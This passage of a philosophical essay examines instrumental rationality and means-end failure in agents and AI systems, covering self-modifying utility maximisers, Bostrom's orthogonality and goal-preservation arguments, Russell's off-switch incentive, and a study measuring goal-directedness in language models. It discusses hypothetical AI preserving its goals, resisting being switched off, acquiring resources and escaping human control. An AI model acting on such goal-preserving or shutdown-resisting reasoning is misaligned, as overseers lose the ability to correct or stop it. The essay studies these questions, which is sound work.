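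The argument looks weaker if we replace the minimal definition with a requirement to maximise expected utility. Decision theorists normally apply an agent's present utility function to all the consequences of an option, including those after a change in the agent. If the paperclip machine treats switching as one of its options, it will choose 20 over 10, and choosing 10 would be irrational. A mere change of mind might still escape criticism, because the agent need not have considered and selected it as an option. But many people who expect AI systems to protect their goals are thinking of a maximiser that weighs possible modifications to itself, and the timing argument gives the wrong result for that kind of agent.

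### Agents that rewrite their own utility functions

Tom Everitt, Daniel Filan, Mayank Daswani and Marcus Hutter studied such maximisers in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016). In their model, an agent repeatedly acts and receives an observation from its environment, and some of its actions change how it will choose in future. The results depend on how the agent estimates future value.

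A *hedonistic* agent scores each future step using the utility function it will have at that step. The paper proves that such an agent will, if it can, modify itself to give everything the highest possible score.

An *ignorant* agent judges the future by its present utility function but wrongly assumes that modifying itself will not affect what it does later. An ignorant paperclip machine would expect to make 20 paperclips even if it changed its goal to making cakes. It therefore has no reason to make the change or to refuse it, and may modify itself in a way that is disastrous by its present utility function.

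A *realistic* agent uses its present utility function and also foresees that a modified version of itself would behave differently. It expects 10 paperclips if it switches. Everitt and his co-authors prove that such an agent modifies itself only when doing so loses nothing by its present utility function. They conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent both anticipates the consequences of modifications and evaluates them with its present utility function. "Harmless" here means harmless by the agent's own present standard. If that standard is bad, other people may not want an agent that reliably protects it.

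One reader suggested that the timing argument merely restates the theorem about hedonistic agents. Southan denied this, and the claims do differ. Under the theorem, a hedonistic agent *will* change its utility function because doing so raises its score, whereas Southan, Ward and Semler say only that an agent would not be irrational for changing its goal.

The theorems also do not settle the disagreement with the critics. Everitt and his co-authors show what an agent will do, given a way of evaluating the future, but they do not show that rationality requires any particular way of evaluating it. Someone who thinks it requires the realistic agent's method needs a separate argument. The most natural one is that Marian, the mother and the paperclip machine all aim at outcomes in the world, and that these outcomes do not become less relevant to a present decision because the agent will later stop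 caring about them.

### Must a rational agent look ahead?

Several critics thought that the timing argument covers only myopic agents, which consider only their next step. As the table shows, a machine that scores only the first day has no reason to protect its end overnight. But the critics pointed out that the myopia would have to be extreme. Planning two steps ahead is usually enough to give an agent a reason not to change its end, and a machine that could not plan that far would probably be unable to rewrite its own goals.

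Southan replied that it is irrelevant whether the agent is myopic. The argument is supposed to apply to Marian, who is not myopic, since she knows exactly what will happen if she ignores the button. Southan thought the real disagreement was about what it is to have a goal, as Herd had when he objected to goals without desire.

Still, if short-sighted agents can be instrumentally rational, some agents will drop their ends blamelessly, whatever we decide about Marian. The failure-based definition allows for this. Suppose that Marian never thinks about the next day, and so never comes to believe that she has to press the button. Like the swimmer who has never heard of registration, she doesn't believe that her end requires this step, so she commits no means-end failure when the goal lapses.

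In *Instrumentally Rational Myopic Planning* (2004), Chrisoula Andreou argues that myopic planning can be instrumentally rational even when the agent has plenty of time to deliberate, and that human beings do engage in it. Many philosophers assume instead that only a shortage of time could excuse an agent from planning ahead. A novelist, for example, might plan only the scene she is about to write. She is set on finishing the book, but she has found that the next scene generally occurs to her once she has written this one. Although she has no plan for the ending, she neglects nothing she believes she must do now to finish the book.

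This works for the novelist because her scenes together form a book, but it would not work for Tenenbaum's baker, who never leaves the radio to finish his cake.

If Tenenbaum is right about the baker, step 1 of the timing argument is too strict, because an agent can violate means-rationality over a period without violating it at any particular time. But this does not immediately help Marian's critics. The baker has, throughout the evening, the end of making a cake, so we can hold him to it over that whole period, whereas Marian has her end for only one day. On that day she painted half the wall, which is as much as anyone could ask of her.

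A better answer distinguishes what someone completes in a moment from what she is in the middle of doing. Nobody bakes a cake in a moment, but at nine o'clock a man can be in the middle of baking one, and he can be doing it badly. On the first evening, Marian is in the middle of painting a wall. Walking past the button is a poor way to go about it, for the same reason that leaving the lid off the paint would be. We can say this on the first evening, without waiting to see what she wants in the morning.

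### Random desires

An agent can drop its ends without being irrational, but this doesn't tell us how often a rational agent would. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* uses decision theory to investigate this sort of question. He imagines a perfectly instrumentally rational agent (named Sia in an earlier draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*) whose desires are unknown to us. To represent our ignorance, he treats her intrinsic desires, those for things in themselves, as randomly selected, and asks whether instrumental rationality makes some choices more likely than others.

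A simple way to select Sia's desires at random is to list the possible outcomes and draw a number for how much she wants each one, independently and from the same bell curve. If she must choose between three outcomes, each is equally likely to be the one she prefers, so we can't predict her choice from her instrumental rationality. But Gallow finds that biases appear once her choices involve chance or affect her later choices.

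One is a bias towards options that leave less to chance. Suppose Sia has three options, one with a certain outcome and two that are each a coin toss between two outcomes. The value of a coin toss to her is the average of two draws, and averages tend to lie closer to the middle than single draws do. The certain option is therefore more likely to be either very good or very bad to her. Because she picks the best of the three, only the very good values help an option get chosen. In this case, Sia chooses the certain option about 37 per cent of the time and each coin toss about 32 per cent of the time.

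Another is a bias towards keeping one's desires, as Bostrom conjectured. Suppose that Sia can keep her desires and choose tomorrow between two outcomes, or let someone replace them with a random set and choose tomorrow between two other outcomes. If she keeps them, she will get whichever of the first pair she now prefers. If she lets them be replaced, her future choice will be no better than a coin toss from her present point of view. With the same bell curve, she will prefer to keep her desires about 70 per cent of the time. In the remaining cases, she likes the second pair so much more that she prefers even a random choice between them.

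Gallow also finds a bias towards choices that leave more options open later. If one path lets Sia pick from three outcomes and another from two, her favourite of the five lies on the first path three times out of five.

These are tendencies of varying strength, and they follow from assuming that an agent's desires are independent draws from a bell curve, which nobody believes of real agents. People who want one kind of outcome usually want similar ones too, and engineers do not choose objectives at random. Gallow concludes that the biases lend at best weak support to Bostrom's view that superintelligent machines would be catastrophic by default.

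The bias towards keeping desires also depends on how Sia evaluates the future. She uses her current desires to judge what a new set of desires would lead her to do. If she judged each day by that day's desires, she would have no such reason to keep her current ones. So Gallow's result shows that an agent that evaluates the future in the standard way will often favour keeping its desires. Southan can accept this, having agreed that keeping a goal is usually instrumentally rational. The result does not show that Southan, Ward and Semler are wrong about what means-rationality forbids.

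There may also be reasons to expect AI systems to protect their ends that are unrelated to a general theory of rationality. One participant in the debate argued that AI systems are likely to have self-protecting preferences because humans roughly have them, nobody has a good plan for building very useful systems without them, and current AI systems already seem to have them to a small degree. Southan found this plausible and said the timing paper had "a narrow target", the claim that instrumental rationality by itself leads agents to preserve their goals. Southan added that the alternative argument needs more assumptions than Bostrom might like, or than Stephen Omohundro might, who had earlier argued that AI systems would tend to preserve their goals. Both wanted conclusions about any likely superintelligence, however different from humans and from today's machines.

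Those extra assumptions may not be a serious problem for someone deciding how to treat a particular machine, since she can examine it. She would also have little reason to be reassured if it changed its ends easily. Dan Hendrycks, who writes about catastrophic risks from AI, does not assume that AI systems will keep their goals, and he considers gradual goal drift a danger in itself.

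## Machines with fixed objectives

Some machines cannot drop their ends at all. Suppose an engineer writes a program to run the heating in an office building. Its objective is to have every office at 20 degrees when people arrive on weekday mornings. The program predicts the weather, orders fuel and plans when to light the boiler. It can revise any of its plans but not the objective. One argument for applying the failure-based definition to machines like this runs as follows:

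1. An agent is instrumentally rational if and only if it is free of means-end failure.
2. Being free of means-end failure puts no limit on what the agent's ends are.
3. An objective that someone else has fixed can serve as a machine's end.
4. So a machine can be fully instrumentally rational about any objective that someone fixes for it.

The conclusion does not quite follow, because a definition can permit something that is still impossible. Step 2 implies that the definition permits a machine that counts grains of sand, but not that anyone could build one. Some odd objectives are also exceptions. Suppose a machine's objective is to neglect, before midnight, some means it believes necessary for another of its ends. If it neglects one, it fails that other end, and if it neglects none, it fails this objective. We should therefore set aside objectives that refer to the agent's own rationality.

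### Intelligence and efficiency

Bostrom (2012) gives the best-known version of the argument in *The Superintelligent Will*. His orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean something like instrumental rationality, that is, skill at prediction, planning and means-end reasoning. Since such skill can serve any goal, he thinks an extremely intelligent machine could care only about calculating the decimals of pi.

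Hume's view that beliefs alone cannot motivate would support Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, but Bostrom does not rely on it. Even if some beliefs can motivate, a machine might have other desires strong enough to override them, or might be very intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs. He adds that a machine might be too alien to have beliefs or desires. The failure-based definition assesses agents by their own beliefs about means, so it would not apply to a machine without beliefs.

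Derek Parfit described a man who seems to be a counterexample. The man cares in the ordinary way about all his future pains and pleasures except those on future Tuesdays, to which he is indifferent. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight pain on Wednesday, although when Tuesday comes he minds the agony as much as anyone would. Parfit thought this indifference irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but replies that the man could still be impeccable at prediction, planning and choosing means, and so highly intelligent in the relevant sense.

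In *Superintelligence as superethical*, Petersen (2016) disagrees, using Sharon Street's more detailed version of the case. Hortense books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little money on anaesthetic. She knows she will be horrified on Tuesday and cancel, so she may need to hire thugs to carry her to the hospital. Petersen thinks Hortense in effect changes her final goals twice a week. Since Bostrom holds that agents have an instrumental reason to protect their goals, he should call her instrumentally irrational.

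The failure-based definition supports Bostrom on this point. Hortense hires the thugs on Monday and hides from them on Tuesday. Each day she takes the means to the end she has that day, so she commits no means-end failure, even if the week goes badly for her.

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong thinks that even "intelligence" has too many connotations, and suggests "efficiency" instead. An efficient agent can solve problems effectively with limited knowledge and resources. Its efficiency depends on whether it achieves its goals in a wide range of situations, not on how it does so.

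A machine that never commits a means-end failure can still be inefficient, or even quite incompetent. If the heating program forecasts the weather very badly, the offices will often be cold, but the program may still do everything it believes necessary to warm them. Anyone who fears machines that never commit means-end failures must therefore also assume that these machines are skilful.

Armstrong also argues that skilful machines with almost any goal are possible. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complex for it to use, such as one that takes twenty years to check. For any other measurable goal, we can define a reward signal and imagine an ideal agent that maximises it. The standard example is AIXI, which is defined mathematically but which no computer could run. An agent with AIXI's powers could design the best machine for its goal that could exist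 in our world. Anyone who denies that a skilful machine with this goal is possible must say that even this designer would fail, and that a human society would fail too after working on the problem for a million years.

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Armstrong argues only against an extreme opponent, who thinks all superintelligences designed by humans would have one of a few goals. It also objects that his wording suggests high intelligence is almost equally likely to go with any goal. This criticism is fair, since his argument supports a claim about what is possible, not what is likely. But the argument for applying the definition to machines needs only the possibility.

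*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the separation of intelligence from values unrealistic, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. The heating program's knowledge similarly depends on its objective, so it includes a great deal about boilers and nothing about poetry. But another program could be equally skilful at pursuing a different objective.

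### Thermostats and planners

It is less clear whether a fixed objective can be a machine's end, because people also set objectives for very simple devices. Does a thermostat set to 20 degrees have the end of keeping the room at 20 degrees? Under Armstrong's informal test, an agent has goals if it achieves similar outcomes from very different starting positions. The thermostat passes, since the room reaches 20 degrees whether it starts at 5 or 15. A marble in a bowl also passes, since it settles at the bottom wherever in the bowl it is released.

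The failure-based definition also requires beliefs about means, or something that plays the same role. In a simple thermostat, a strip of metal bends as the room cools and closes a switch. Nothing in the device represents the boiler, or the fact that the room will warm up only if the boiler lights. If the fuel runs out, the switch stays closed. The thermostat has no beliefs about which steps are necessary, so it has not neglected a step it believed necessary. For the same reason, a thermostat whose switch sticks is broken but not instrumentally irrational.

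The heating program, by contrast, has a model of the building that predicts the offices will be cold on Monday unless the program orders fuel by Thursday. If it keeps its objective and this prediction, but a scheduling fault stops it from trying to place the order, it has failed much as Anna did.

Shea argues in *Representation and Agency* that agents characteristically have mechanisms for keeping their representations coherent, and that the sophistication of these mechanisms is one dimension of agency. A system with more complex ways of choosing behaviour runs a greater risk that one of its outputs will undermine another. A thermostat with one switch has little to coordinate, but a program that controls both radiators and windows might heat a room while letting in cold air, so it needs some way to prevent this.

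### Ends that come from outside

Someone might accept that the heating program has an end but deny that the end is the program's *own*. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, draws a similar idea from Aristotle's distinction between natural things and artefacts. An oak grows and reproduces because of what it is, so these ends are intrinsic to it. A bed is for sleeping on only because people make and use it for that purpose. Fourie regards advanced AI systems as complex artefacts. Their silicon has no tendency to serve users, just as a bed's wood has no tendency to support sleepers, and people impose the systems' ends through design, training and deployment.

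This may be right about where a machine's ends come from, but the failure-based definition does not depend on their origin. Even if Anna's club talked her into racing, she can fail to take the means once she is set on it. The heating program's objective determines which plans it selects, whereas the bed's purpose does not control anything the bed does. Bostrom likewise suggests that an agent may not have a set of motivations unless they are functionally integrated with its decision processes. If the engineer wrote "keep the offices warm" only in a comment that the program never reads, she would have stated her purpose without giving the program an end.

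Fourie also discusses hypothetical necessity, which concerns what must be true for an end to be achieved. A bed needs a strong frame to support a sleeper, and an AI system that pursues an end for a long time needs certain conditions to hold. Fourie thinks that this explains why such systems tend to acquire resources or preserve themselves, and that we should manage these tendencies as features of the systems instead of trying to eliminate them as faults. However, hypothetical necessity does not depend on beliefs, so a bed with a weak frame lacks something its purpose requires, but this is not a means-end failure.

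People may impose different ends on different parts of a system. The company that sells the heating program wants to make a profit, but profit is not one of the program's ends if the program does not use it in planning. The company's purposes may bear on whether the program is malfunctioning, but they do not determine whether it has neglected a means to its end.

### Testing for intention

An observer may be unable to find a machine's ends by reading its code. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) propose a definition of intention that we can apply by observing behaviour. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome if, were that outcome guaranteed, some other action would be just as good for the agent. Suppose Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If he were certain to get the money anyway, he would have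 no reason to start the fire, so he intends to get the money. He does not intend to destroy the car, because he would still start the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway.

More formally, let π be the agent's policy, π′ a policy that it could have followed instead, and Y a set of outcomes that π causes. The agent intends Y if there is some π′ such that:

Expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π′ with Y fixed as it would be under π

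and no smaller set would satisfy this condition. The restriction to the smallest set excludes side effects. Fixing both the insurance payment and the destruction of the car would satisfy the inequality, but fixing the payment is enough. (The full definition also specifies the circumstances in which the agent intends each outcome.)

The definition counts means as intended, as well as ends. If a robot needs coffee beans to fetch coffee, it intends to get them, because it could skip getting them if someone guaranteed it would have them. The same is true of resisting attempts to switch it off before it has fetched the coffee.

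We need to know the agent's beliefs and utilities to apply the inequality, so Ward and colleagues also define *behavioural intention*, which requires only that the agent would change its policy if the outcome were fixed. Their examples include agents trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player tries to collect a coin. One agent trained with the coin always at the far right of the level. When researchers placed the coin directly in front of this agent, it still headed for the far right. Ward and colleagues conclude that it did not intend to get the coin. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, adapted to the coin's position. So a machine rewarded for pursuing an objective may not acquire that objective as an end.

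Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their behavioural definition of intention covers a very broad range of systems, but it is unclear whether it covers a thermostat. If we keep the room warm by other means, the thermostat leaves the boiler off, which looks like a change in behaviour. But if a policy is a rule for responding to each possible reading, the thermostat's policy has not changed, because it still turns on the boiler whenever the room is below 20 degrees. In CoinRun, however, they count a change in where the agent goes as a change in policy. By that standard, the thermostat intends to warm the room.

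The test is also of limited use in detecting means-end failure. It concerns the intention with which an agent acts, not its intentions for the future. Anna on her sofa is doing nothing that will cause her to race, so the test does not imply that she intends to. Ward and colleagues also prove that behavioural intention matches the definition based on utilities only under certain assumptions. One is that the agent would choose an optimal policy however we changed its environment, which is least plausible for agents that fail to take the means to their ends.

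### Losing one of the ways out

Anna could resolve her incoherence by intending to register, giving up the race, or giving up her belief that she had to register. The heating program cannot give up its objective. *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) points out that AIXI can't either, because it has no way to revise its reward function. If the heating program also has overwhelming evidence that it must order fuel, and cannot ignore that evidence, it can become coherent only by intending to order the fuel. The madman would be in the same position if he could give up neither his war nor his belief about the button.

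This does not turn the wide-scope reading into the narrow one, because rationality still requires the whole conditional. To conclude that rationality requires the program to intend to order fuel, we need the further principle that if rationality requires a conditional whose first part the agent cannot make false, it also requires the second part. This principle is more plausible than the one philosophers widely reject, which would apply even if the agent could easily change its mind.

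The wide-scope reading therefore loses one of its advantages when a machine has a bad end. The ruler who could stay in power only by intending to kill his rival could at least give up power. A machine with the fixed objective of keeping him there has no such option, so the rival's safety depends on someone else changing its objective or switching it off.

Fixed objectives can also make means-end failure unavoidable. Suppose the engineer gives the heating program a second objective, to stay within a monthly budget. In a very cold January, the program calculates that it can warm the offices only by ordering more fuel, and stay within budget only by not ordering more. Tenenbaum would say that a rational agent gives up one of these ends, but the program cannot give up either. Whatever it does, it will neglect a means that it believes necessary. So even if a machine can be fully instrumentally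 rational in pursuing any single objective, it cannot be fully rational in pursuing every combination of objectives. The engineer could avoid the problem by giving the program a single objective that weighs warmth against cost.

### Failing the designer's aim

A machine can achieve its objective perfectly and still defeat its designer's aim. Ward and colleagues describe a system that recommends videos and gets a utility of 1 if the user watches and 0 if she does not. The user prefers either comedy or drama, and the system has this information. She will watch any video that matches her preference, but also any addictive video. Offering what she prefers and always offering addictive videos are therefore both optimal policies, each with an expected utility of 1.

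Suppose the designer wanted users to enjoy themselves and assumed that they would watch only what they enjoyed. If the system recommends addictive videos, her aim fails, but the system has not neglected any means to its own objective. The designer need not have committed a means-end failure either, because she acted on a false belief about means, like the man who mistook petrol for gin. Armstrong observes that programmers may give a machine exactly the goals they meant to give it and realise only later that they wanted different ones.

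### A machine that is uncertain what people want

The computer scientist Stuart Russell (not the Russell who criticised Korsgaard) thinks that fixed objectives are a basic flaw in AI design. Müller and Cannon quote his account of what he calls the standard model, in which engineers build machines that optimise and then give them objectives to pursue. He calls the difficulty the King Midas problem, according to Wright and Sparks's *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI* (2023). Midas wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, and starved because it did. We are likewise bad at specifying what we want precisely enough to avoid harmful results.

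Stuart Russell proposes that machines should pursue human objectives while remaining uncertain what those objectives are. Such a machine has an incentive to ask people before acting and to let them switch it off.

To see why, suppose the heating program must decide whether to heat the building over a holiday weekend. It thinks there is a 0.6 chance that people want this, in which case heating has a value of 10, and a 0.4 chance that they do not, in which case it has a value of −10. If asking costs nothing and people answer correctly, the expected values are:

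Heat without asking: (0.6 × 10) + (0.4 × −10) = 2

Ask, and heat only if people say yes: (0.6 × 10) + (0.4 × 0) = 6

Do nothing: 0

The program does best by asking. If it were certain that people wanted the heating, it would have no incentive to ask, because asking and heating without asking would both have a value of 10. The incentive also depends on people knowing what they want. If they gave the wrong answer 40 per cent of the time, asking would have an expected value of (0.6 × 0.6 × 10) + (0.4 × 0.4 × −10) = 2, the same as heating without asking.

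On the failure-based definition, the new program is no less instrumental than the old one, although Wright and Sparks describe this proposal as an important retreat from purely instrumental conceptions of rational agency. The program still has an end that it cannot revise, which is to do what people want, and it is uncertain only about what this involves. Warming the offices is now a means rather than an end, so the program can give it up when people say they would rather save fuel.

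If the program never asks, it is in the same position as Anna when she sent the email. It might guess correctly, so it commits no means-end failure under the minimal version of the definition, even though asking has three times the expected value of heating without asking.

### Judging ends as well as means

Wright and Sparks think Stuart Russell should have gone further, because people sometimes want things that are not good, and a machine could be very effective at providing them. They hold that such a machine is not really intelligent unless it does what there is good reason to do. They want machines to reason about which ends to have as well as how to achieve them. Sparks and Wright (2023) draw on Aristotle to develop an alternative to the economic model of rational agency.

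In the student thesis *Is AI intelligent because of its instrumental rationality?*, Guan also argues that performing well is not enough for intelligence. A student may solve a mathematics problem by blindly following a procedure, and a homeowner may get rich because house prices in his neighbourhood happen to rise. These examples are more effective against Armstrong's "efficiency" than against the failure-based definition, which gives the homeowner no credit for luck.

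The objection from Wright and Sparks is partly about how to use the word "intelligent". Bostrom avoided "rationality" in stating his thesis because some philosophers use that word for something more demanding. He also warned that a system could fall short of demanding norms and still be very powerful. If we don't call such a system intelligent, we will still need a word for what it is good at.

The proposal to build machines that respond to good reasons is compatible with the failure-based definition, which is not about what machines we should build. But it may weaken a machine's incentive to consult us. We are usually well placed to know what we want, so a machine that aims to satisfy our wants has an obvious reason to ask us, while one that aims to do what is good has less reason to ask if it thinks it is a better judge of that than we are.

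Müller and Cannon think that a common argument that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity has two true premises that use "intelligence" in different senses. The first premise, that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, is about *general* intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater. The second premise, that any level of intelligence can go with any goals, is about *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find ways to reach a given goal.

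If both premises are about general intelligence, the second is doubtful, because humans can reflect on and revise their goals, and a superintelligence should be able to as well. If both are about instrumental intelligence, the first is doubtful. A chess program can play far better than any human with no information about the world beyond the board, so it is unclear how such a program could escape our control.

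Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. Suppose an AI whose goal is to make paperclips considers whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It needs a standard to judge by, and its present standard is the number of paperclips, so it will usually keep its goal. It can understand the claim that killing all humans is bad, but if "bad" means "leads to fewer paperclips", it may correctly conclude that the claim is false. Greater intelligence would not help it to accept a claim that is false in this sense.

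Häggström allows for exceptions. A more powerful AI might threaten to destroy the paperclip maker and every paperclip it finds, but offer to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the paperclip maker adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. The paperclip maker would then do best to change its goal. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) distinguishes a strong thesis, that almost any combination of intelligence and final goal is possible in *any* environment, from a weak one, that each is possible in *some* environment. The threat is a problem only for the strong thesis. If the paperclip maker's objective were fixed, it could not accept the offer, but this would not be a means-end failure, because the definition excludes failures to do what the agent could not have tried to do.

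Häggström is less convincing about whether an AI could come to see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. He answers that an AI that changed its goal for this reason would have had a different goal from the start, which was to maximise paperclips until it found something worthier. But if this is true of every such change, then the claim that a paperclip maximiser would not change its goal in this way is true by definition, and we learn nothing from it about what intelligent machines will do. His interpretation of "bad" is also controversial, since moral realists believe that some things are bad whatever anyone's goals are. He accepts that his argument leaves some questions about moral realism unsettled.

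The failure-based definition does not require us to settle this dispute. Müller and Cannon agree that instrumental intelligence can be combined with any goal, and the definition concerns only how agents pursue the ends they have. Under this definition, agents may reflect on their ends, but being unable to do so is not a failure.

### Objectives that need filling in

Petersen doubts that anyone could fix a complex objective in advance. Even "maximise paperclips" leaves open whether staples count, whether clips 20 nanometres long count, and whether clips count if nobody will ever be able to use them because the machine has turned all the paper and people into clips. Programmers could answer some of these questions, but not all. Petersen concludes that a superintelligence would have to learn any complex final goal.

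Petersen argues that a machine can correct its own goal by seeking overall coherence among its beliefs and possible goals. The difficulty is that if the machine corrects its goal by some standard, meeting that standard seems to have been its real goal all along, and if it has no standard, the change is arbitrary and the machine has learned nothing. Petersen responds that coherence is too formal to be a goal itself. People seem to reason like this when they work out what they really want. Scrooge, for example, comes to value warmth and cheer over money, and we think he has improved his goals, not just changed them.

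Petersen argues that because software can copy and modify itself, a machine will see no sharp line between its future self and other successors that share its goals. On this view, it will also try to make its goals cohere with those of its predecessors, including its human designers. The designers' goals are connected to other people's, so the machine will end up looking for coherence among everyone's goals, which Petersen thinks is plausibly just what ethical reasoning is.

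One could object that learning what people mean by "paperclip" does not require sharing their reasons for wanting paperclips. The heating program might consult the engineer's notes to check whether a corridor counts as an office, without adopting the comfort of the staff as a goal. Petersen himself puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at only about 30 per cent, and concedes that his argument may not apply to a machine with a simple, precisely specified goal.

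The point about incomplete objectives is more secure, and it limits where the definition applies. If nothing settles whether corridors count as offices, there is no fact about whether the program neglects a necessary means when it leaves the corridor radiators off. The same problem arises with the man who wanted a saucer of mud but had no view about whether dried mud would do.

### Promoting a goal

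A means must help to bring about an end, but it is hard to say how. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, considers the view that an action promotes a goal if it raises the goal's probability above some baseline. Choosing that baseline is difficult.

Suppose the baseline is how likely the goal would be if the agent did nothing. Artie wants a job at Princeton and will get it only if he does nothing after applying. Doing nothing clearly promotes his goal, but it cannot make the goal more likely than the baseline. Suppose instead that the baseline is how likely the goal would be if the agent did not perform the action. In a second case, Artie can get the job by writing to either the head of department or the dean, and if he did not write to one, he would write to the other. Writing to the head guarantees him the job, but he would be just as certain to get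 it if he did not write to her, so by this standard writing to her does not promote his goal.

A third baseline is how likely the goal was just before the agent acted. Artie now has the job and wants tenure. There is a 0.88 chance that he will publish regularly, a 0.1 chance that he will publish sporadically, and a 0.02 chance that he will never publish. These would give him a 0.95, 0.75 and 0.001 chance of tenure respectively, so his overall chance is:

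(0.88 × 0.95) + (0.1 × 0.75) + (0.02 × 0.001) ≈ 0.911

If he publishes sporadically, his chance falls to 0.75. By this standard, publishing sporadically works against his goal, although it is much better than never publishing.

Sharadin recommends comparing actions directly. Doing A rather than B promotes a goal if A makes the goal more likely than B would. Publishing sporadically rather than never promotes tenure, but publishing sporadically rather than regularly does not.

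The minimal version of the failure-based definition avoids this problem because it counts only means that the agent believes are necessary for success. Stronger versions need comparisons between actions. When Anna emailed the club instead of telephoning, her email promoted her goal compared with doing nothing, but not compared with telephoning.

Sharadin uses the comparative account to challenge Bostrom's prediction that superintelligent machines with almost any goal would have reason to acquire extreme amounts of resources. The prediction is incomplete until we say what the alternative is. Gallow's calculations about random desires likewise compare particular options. For almost any goal, acquiring resources may be better than doing nothing, but the prediction is alarming only if acquiring them without limit is also better than acquiring a moderate amount and then doing the task. This may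 be true of a machine whose goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible. It is much less plausible for the heating program, which needs enough fuel for the winter but would gain almost nothing from a second full tank.

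## Measuring means-end failure in trained systems

An engineer can read the heating program's objective in its code. Nobody can do this with a language model, a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train the network to predict the next token in a vast body of text, then usually train it further to follow instructions, avoid harm and complete tasks. Training adjusts the network until its output scores well, but does not write an objective into it. If the developers connect the model to tools, such as a web browser, it can work as an agent. A user tells it what to do in an ordinary written instruction, called a prompt.

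Suppose a user asks a trained agent to register Anna for her race, and no registration arrives. The agent may have been unable to fill in the form. It may have had a different end, such as finishing quickly. Or it may have had the end of registering Anna and concluded that it must submit the form, but malfunctioned and not submitted it. Only the last case is a means-end failure. Many combinations of ends and errors fit any behaviour, so an observer needs more evidence than the missing registration to tell which case occurred.

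One approach is to treat the training objective as the model's end. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023) survey research on rationality in AI in *(Ir)rationality in AI* and find no agreed definition of a rational agent. They observe that language models contradict themselves, invent facts and reproduce human biases. They argue that the models appear irrational because developers train them to predict the next token, while people judge the output by whether it is true and makes sense. They call this mismatch the GenAI Evaluation Paradox, and say that output that looks irrational to a human reader can be rational from a technical perspective.

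The mismatch is real, but it does not show that a model inventing a fact is achieving an end of its own. A model may not acquire the objective its trainers reward, as happened with the agent in CoinRun. The first stage of training adjusts the network according to how well it predicts tokens, but this does not establish that the network plans its answers in order to predict well.

The distinction between competence and performance is useful for measuring means-end failure in trained systems. Competence is what a system knows and can do, and performance is what it shows on a particular test. A system may perform poorly because the test does not suit it.

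### Ability and effort

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate what models can do from what they bother to do. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and they measure it like this:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result at full ability − random result)

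A model that makes full use of its abilities scores 1, and one that does no better than random choice scores 0. If the task is to build a tall tower, for example, random choices might produce towers of 15 cm on average. A model that could build 17 cm towers but builds 16 cm towers would then score (16 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.5. A less capable model that could build only 16 cm towers would score 1 for the same towers.

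The tasks take place in a simulated world of three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. In one task, the model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. It can measure each block any number of times, but each measurement is noisy, with a typical error of about 10 per cent of the block's height. To find out how well a model can measure, Everitt and colleagues also asked it only to estimate the height of one block. They then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size as the model's and chose the two blocks that seemed tallest. They used the builder's average result as the result the model would get if it used its full ability.

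Other tasks require the model to divide the blocks between two towers of nearly equal height. In one version, it also has to build the towers while the simulation replaces a fifth of its actions with random ones and sometimes interrupts with an excerpt from Wikipedia.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in March and April 2025, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their shortfall was small enough to be due to chance. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building an arrangement they were given, but did no better than the other models when they also had to work out the arrangement, so they received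 lower goal-directedness scores.

In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and went ahead without them. This closely resembles Anna on her sofa, except that the model did not write that more measurements were *necessary*, and it might have built good towers without them. On the minimal version of the failure-based definition, it is in the same position as Anna when she emailed the club instead of telephoning. The score sets a more demanding standard, because it measures how far an agent falls short of the best its abilities allow.

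The study measures models against the end stated in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may also have trained the models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, and that people likewise trade off their explicit goals against saving energy. A model that stops measuring early may therefore be competently pursuing two ends. Encouragement in the prompt ("really go for it") improved Gemini 2.0 Flash's results and discouragement worsened them, but even the encouraged model did not use its full ability. So the score helps rule out inability, but a low score could still come from either a malfunction or a competing end.

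Even ruling out inability depends on assumptions. The model has to understand how the small tasks fit into the large one. Judging by the logs, the models nearly always did, although some needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best. The small tasks also have to demand less goal-directedness than the large ones. If a model doesn't use its full ability even when it has only one block to measure, the test underestimates that ability and the model's goal-directedness score comes out too high. Everitt and colleagues also used only one kind of environment, and they left out models that reason at length before answering because these often made up the environment's replies.

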